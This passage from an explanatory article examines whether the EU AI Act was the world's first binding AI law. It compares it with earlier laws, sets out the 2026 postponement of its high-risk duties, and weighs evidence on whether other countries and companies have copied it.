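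A company can often avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee really does decide. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023, the day before the AI Act deal, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Article 22 also doesn't cover deepfakes or the safety of medical devices that use AI.

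Neither the French law nor the GDPR mentions AI, and both apply equally to a simple formula on an old mainframe. Speed limits apply to self-driving cars too, but few people would call them laws on self-driving cars. The two laws are better evidence against the idea that AI was unregulated before 2024 than against any of Benifei's phrases.

### The candidates compared

| Law | Adopted | In force | Binding force | Statute | Horizontal scope | Penalties of its own |
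|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French data protection law | January 1978 | in stages, by 1980 | yes | yes | yes, but not specific to AI | criminal penalties for some breaches |
| GDPR, Article 22 | April 2016 | May 2016; applied from May 2018 | yes | yes | yes, but not specific to AI | up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover |
| Illinois interview law | August 2019 | January 2020 | yes | yes, state | no | none |
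| Russia's Law 123-FZ | April 2020 | July 2020 | on registered companies | yes | yes, in Moscow only | no fines |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | November 2021 | January 2023 | yes | yes, city | no | up to 1,500 dollars per violation |
| China's three sets of rules | 2021 to 2023 | March 2022 to August 2023 | yes | no | no | small fines or suspension, in some |
| Peru's Law 31814 | July 2023 | July 2023 | mostly on the government | yes | yes | none |
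| Utah's S.B. 149 | March 2024 | May 2024 | yes | yes, state | no | up to 2,500 dollars per violation |
| AI Act | May 2024 | August 2024 | yes | yes | yes | up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover |

Article 22 of the GDPR has all four properties and would count as an earlier AI Act if it were specifically about AI. No AI-specific law before the EU's has all four without a large qualification. But the Illinois act alone is enough to refute the phrase "first-ever regulation" in the Socialist group's release.

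### How rare were binding AI laws?

The Swiss government's survey gives some support to Benifei's broader point. UFCOM's *Analisi della regolamentazione sull'intelligenza artificiale in diversi Paesi e regioni del mondo* (2024), the Italian version of the BAKOM comparison, covers 20 countries, six of them in the EU. It found that in autumn 2024 very few countries outside the EU had binding AI-specific instruments in force, and it gives the United States and China as examples of those that did. Canada, Brazil and South Korea were planning horizontal laws but had not finished them.

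"Very few" covers only the countries surveyed, however. Brazil was the only South American country included, so the survey missed Peru's law, and the officials did not examine Russia either. The summary also contradicts itself by listing the United States both among the countries with binding instruments and among those that give the private sector only guidelines. The second description may fit federal policy, but employers in Illinois and New York City already had to follow binding rules.

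### The first AI treaty

On 17 May 2024, four days before EU governments adopted the AI Act, the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

This claim doesn't conflict with Benifei's, because a treaty binds the countries that ratify it, not the companies within them. A country that joins must ensure that its public authorities respect human rights when they use AI. For private companies, it can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other means. Nobody can fine a company under the convention itself, so a government that wants fines also needs a domestic law.

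After its adoption, the treaty still needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It opened for signature in September 2024. The EU was among the first to sign and planned to meet its treaty obligations mainly through the AI Act.

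## Did the Act take effect first, and have other countries copied it?

Before the vote of 14 June 2023, Benifei told the European Parliament that the AI Act would send "a clear message to the rest of the world" about how to regulate AI. According to the Parliament's record, Tudorache spoke next and said that 300 media outlets had covered an earlier committee vote and that 99.6% of the reports were positive. The coverage is some evidence that the world was paying attention, but it doesn't show that other legislatures were copying the Act.

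In November, Benifei made a more definite prediction, telling a conference in New York that he expected the Act to be a "blueprint" for laws elsewhere, according to Reuters' *EU AI Act to serve as blueprint for global rules, Benifei says*. He added that its risk framework "could be applied in a different format, less mandatory than the EU one". This is weaker than predicting that other countries would copy the Act, because he would still be right if a country dropped the bans and large fines but kept the idea of sorting uses of AI by risk.

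In the same talk, he said the EU agreed with much of what other countries were asking companies to commit to voluntarily, but had put it into law. He also hoped for a "common alphabet" that would help countries deal with dangers such as AI weapons. That example is odd because the Act exempts military systems.

### When the duties began

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties start on different dates. The law firm Cooley lists them in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the dates for high-risk AI systems.

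| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of the rules on these models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
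| Ban on sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU was later than China, whose three sets of rules were all in force before the Act existed. The Act also took effect gradually. Its bans applied for six months before its penalties for breaking them did, and developers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them.

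That year ended on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. That may fairly describe the Commission's powers over AI models, but the larger part of the Act, on high-risk systems, was due to take effect the same day and did not.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that it did so because national governments had not done enough to implement the law and companies needed more time to adapt.

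According to the adopted text, much of the blame lies with missing standards. These are technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can test. A company that follows them can presume it meets the law. European standards bodies were late in writing them, and many governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes the same two problems.

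The European Parliament backed the delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The final text received less support in the vote on 16 June. The Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for hiring software and other sensitive uses.

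In *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, Benifei rejected a common argument for loosening the Act, that it holds back innovation. He wrote that people find it easy to blame the law because they look only at the two or three companies that did very well without rules. He argued that they hear much less about the accidents and violations of users' rights in the same unregulated environment. This doesn't settle whether the delay was right, because someone who thinks the Act is good for innovation could still accept that companies need the standards first, or could insist on the original dates.

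In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights network EDRi urged the Parliament and the governments to reject the deal on the delay, arguing that the EU was reopening a law whose most important safeguards had not yet started to apply. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the postponement but wanted "bolder" changes, including a higher threshold for treating an AI model as a large-scale risk.

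One objection is that the high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026) pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could therefore stay outside the rules permanently. For example, a company that launches software for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling new copies after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delay gave companies 16 more months to put such systems on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

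It is also unclear whether the extra time will solve the problem that justified it. In September 2026, a contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) argued that a company that cannot comply because a standard is not ready might still be waiting for it at the new deadline. The contributor also wrote that the Omnibus left open how national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, will work together in practice.

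### South Korea's claim to be first

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the South Korean government presented it as the world's first comprehensive AI law to be fully in force. But the EU was the first to adopt a comprehensive law, as the Council adopted the AI Act seven months before South Korea's National Assembly passed the Basic Act on 26 December 2024.

The Korean claim is strong because the law's duties for "high-impact" AI are close to the EU's high-risk rules and started almost two years earlier than the EU's will. High-impact AI is the law's main category and includes systems used in health care, drinking water supply, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide such systems must manage the risks, keep a human in charge and be able to explain the results.

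In December 2026, software that ranks job applicants would be subject to binding AI rules in Seoul and in New York City, where the rules have applied since 2023. In Milan, the AI Act's high-risk duties for the same software would still be a year away, although the EU's data protection law and the ban on reading employees' emotions would already apply.

There are two good objections. First, when the Korean law took effect, the AI Act's bans had already applied for almost a year, and its duties on general-purpose models for over five months. Second, the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars. For a large technology company, the legal duty may matter more than the fine.

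The EU AI Act took effect before South Korea's law if one binding part is enough to count. If the whole law has to apply, South Korea's was first, because the EU Act will not fully apply until August 2028 at the earliest.

### Two forms of the Brussels effect

Benifei's predictions about other countries draw on the "Brussels effect", an idea that the legal scholar Anu Bradford popularized. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two forms. In the *de jure* form, legislators elsewhere use an EU law as a template. In the *de facto* form, companies follow the EU's rules everywhere, even without foreign legislation, because that is simpler than running separate versions of a product.

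The GDPR is the best-known digital example of both. It inspired California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 data protection law, and Apple, Google and other companies adopted its standards worldwide.

Benifei has appealed to both forms. His 2023 "blueprint" remark was about legislators. On a visit to Washington in September 2025, he argued that the Act sets rules for any product entering the European market, so "it regulates the developers everywhere in the world", according to a press release from his host, RegulatingAI (2025). That is too broad, because a Japanese developer has no duties under the Act if its system is not sold in the EU and the system's results are not used there.

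### Have other legislatures copied it?

South Korea's AI law is among the closest to the EU's. Both laws cover AI across sectors and put the heaviest duties on sensitive uses. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to label realistic artificial media, and they add safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Under South Korea's law, a large foreign company may also have to appoint a representative in the country.

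But South Korea left out the EU's list of banned practices, and much of its law is about promoting the industry. Simpson notes in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* that the law supports research, AI adoption and preparing the workforce. The similarities also don't prove copying, because South Korean legislators had been drafting AI bills since 2020, before the Commission made its proposal. So they did not need the EU to give them the idea, though the EU text may plausibly have influenced the details.

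Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, as Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) reported. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and it requires high-risk ones to pass a check against technical requirements. The check is better evidence of EU influence than the risk levels, because many regulators could think of risk levels on their own, whereas checking AI like a product before it goes into use is typical of the EU's method. Systems already in use got 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance, so the Vietnamese law also did not fully apply from its first day.

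Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 encourages companies to cooperate with government safety measures and lets the government name companies that use AI to violate human rights. It has no fines. Japan's law is "less mandatory than the EU one", but it also doesn't adopt the EU's risk categories, so it is hard to count as a version of Benifei's blueprint.

The bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 is much closer to the EU text. It would ban some uses, including social scoring by public authorities, and it lists high-risk ones such as hiring and credit. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation and have a human review the decision. Fines would go up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover. The bill goes beyond the AI Act by requiring AI developers to pay for copyrighted works they train on. The Senate's vote showed that the EU model had political support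 in Brazil, but the bill still had to pass the Chamber of Deputies before it could become law.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is the best example of a bill that the EU Act influenced but that never became law. The Canadian government introduced it in June 2022, 14 months after the Commission proposed the EU Act. The bill imposed duties on "high-impact systems" but left later regulations to define them. After criticism, the government proposed amendments in late 2023 that listed the categories of such systems and added duties for general-purpose ones, partly to bring the bill closer to the EU's. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to 25 million Canadian dollars or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

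This is decent evidence for the modest prediction Benifei made in New York, since several governments have used a risk framework that resembles the EU's, usually with lighter duties or smaller fines. It is weak evidence for copying in the strict sense. None of the three countries that passed laws adopted the EU's whole structure of bans, high-risk rules and heavy fines, and one of the two that tried to come closest gave up.

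### Do companies follow it outside Europe?

The most detailed figures come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reported the study's main result, that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their public statements on AI governance are headquartered outside the EU. The study called this a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible, and strongest where companies had a commercial reason to comply.

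The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those referred to the Act. About 200 companies therefore cited it, and roughly 95 of them, or about 3% of the sample, are from outside the EU. American companies are the largest national group among these non-EU companies, at 35%, or some 33 companies, and over half of the American companies are in information technology.

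The figures also don't show that these companies follow the Act where they don't have to. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing it have no legal obligation to follow it, but being based abroad doesn't exempt a company. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to comply, and it may mention the Act simply for that reason. The data also come from public disclosures and survey answers, as Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* explains, so they measure companies' stated policies better than what their software does. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions.

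Better evidence comes from the developers of the largest models. The study found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI had voluntarily aligned themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, hoping to keep their access to the European market. Some of the measures in the code are hard to confine to Europe. If a developer tests a model for large-scale risks before releasing it in the EU, people in Brazil or India who use the same model benefit from the test too. By contrast, a company can switch off an emotion-reading feature for European workplaces and leave it on elsewhere.

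Companies adopt EU rules worldwide when splitting their product by region would cost too much, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. Some parts of the AI Act meet this condition much better than others, so one would expect an uneven effect, which is roughly what the study found.

### What scholars expected

In 2022, when the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung argued confidently that it would have influence abroad. According to Crum, they listed many ways the law could affect companies and legislators in other countries. Alex Engler, writing the same year, also expected a global impact but thought that many companies would find ways to avoid the requirements or would run their European business separately.

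Crum himself expects less influence, and not only for political reasons. The GDPR dealt with privacy, a problem that regulators already understood fairly well. With AI, nobody yet knows which risks will matter most or which rules will work, so other countries have less reason to accept one regulator's answer. He also finds the Act procedural and open-ended, which makes it harder to use as a ready-made model. The missing technical standards support his view. A country that copied the high-risk chapter word for word in 2026 would have imported requirements that the EU could not yet tell its own companies how to meet.

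As an alternative, Crum proposes "experimentalist governance", in which countries try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow what works, and the EU learns from others as much as they learn from it. He treats this and the Brussels effect as two points on a spectrum, so evidence of some borrowing doesn't refute either. Still, the Korean, Vietnamese and Japanese laws fit experimentalist governance better, because each country picked some features and rejected others.

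Crum's account is less convincing about cooperation. Experimentalism assumes that governments share broad goals, but the United States has openly opposed the EU's approach. Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", and Crum describes how the Trump administration sided with American technology firms against the EU's digital rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the statement did not mention the AI Act as a source.

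Arab News linked the EU's proposed delay to outside pressure, though European companies and governments had also complained about the Act. If American pressure contributed, Washington was influencing the EU's AI rules while the EU hoped to set the standard for everyone else.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024), whose argument Crum also discusses, worry instead that copying the Act might do harm. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, but it uses methods from product safety law, which the EU developed for products like toys and machines. Under these methods, a manufacturer estimates how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, then reduces the risk to an acceptable level. This works reasonably well for a surgical robot, but less well for software that makes thousands of slightly unfair decisions about benefit claims, where no single decision looks serious and the loss of equal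 treatment is hard to quantify.

Their objection matters most for countries with weak courts and data protection authorities. In the EU, someone who suffers discrimination from an AI system can also rely on the GDPR, anti-discrimination law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A country that copies only the AI Act gets the product checks without those other protections, and its government could still say it follows the European model.
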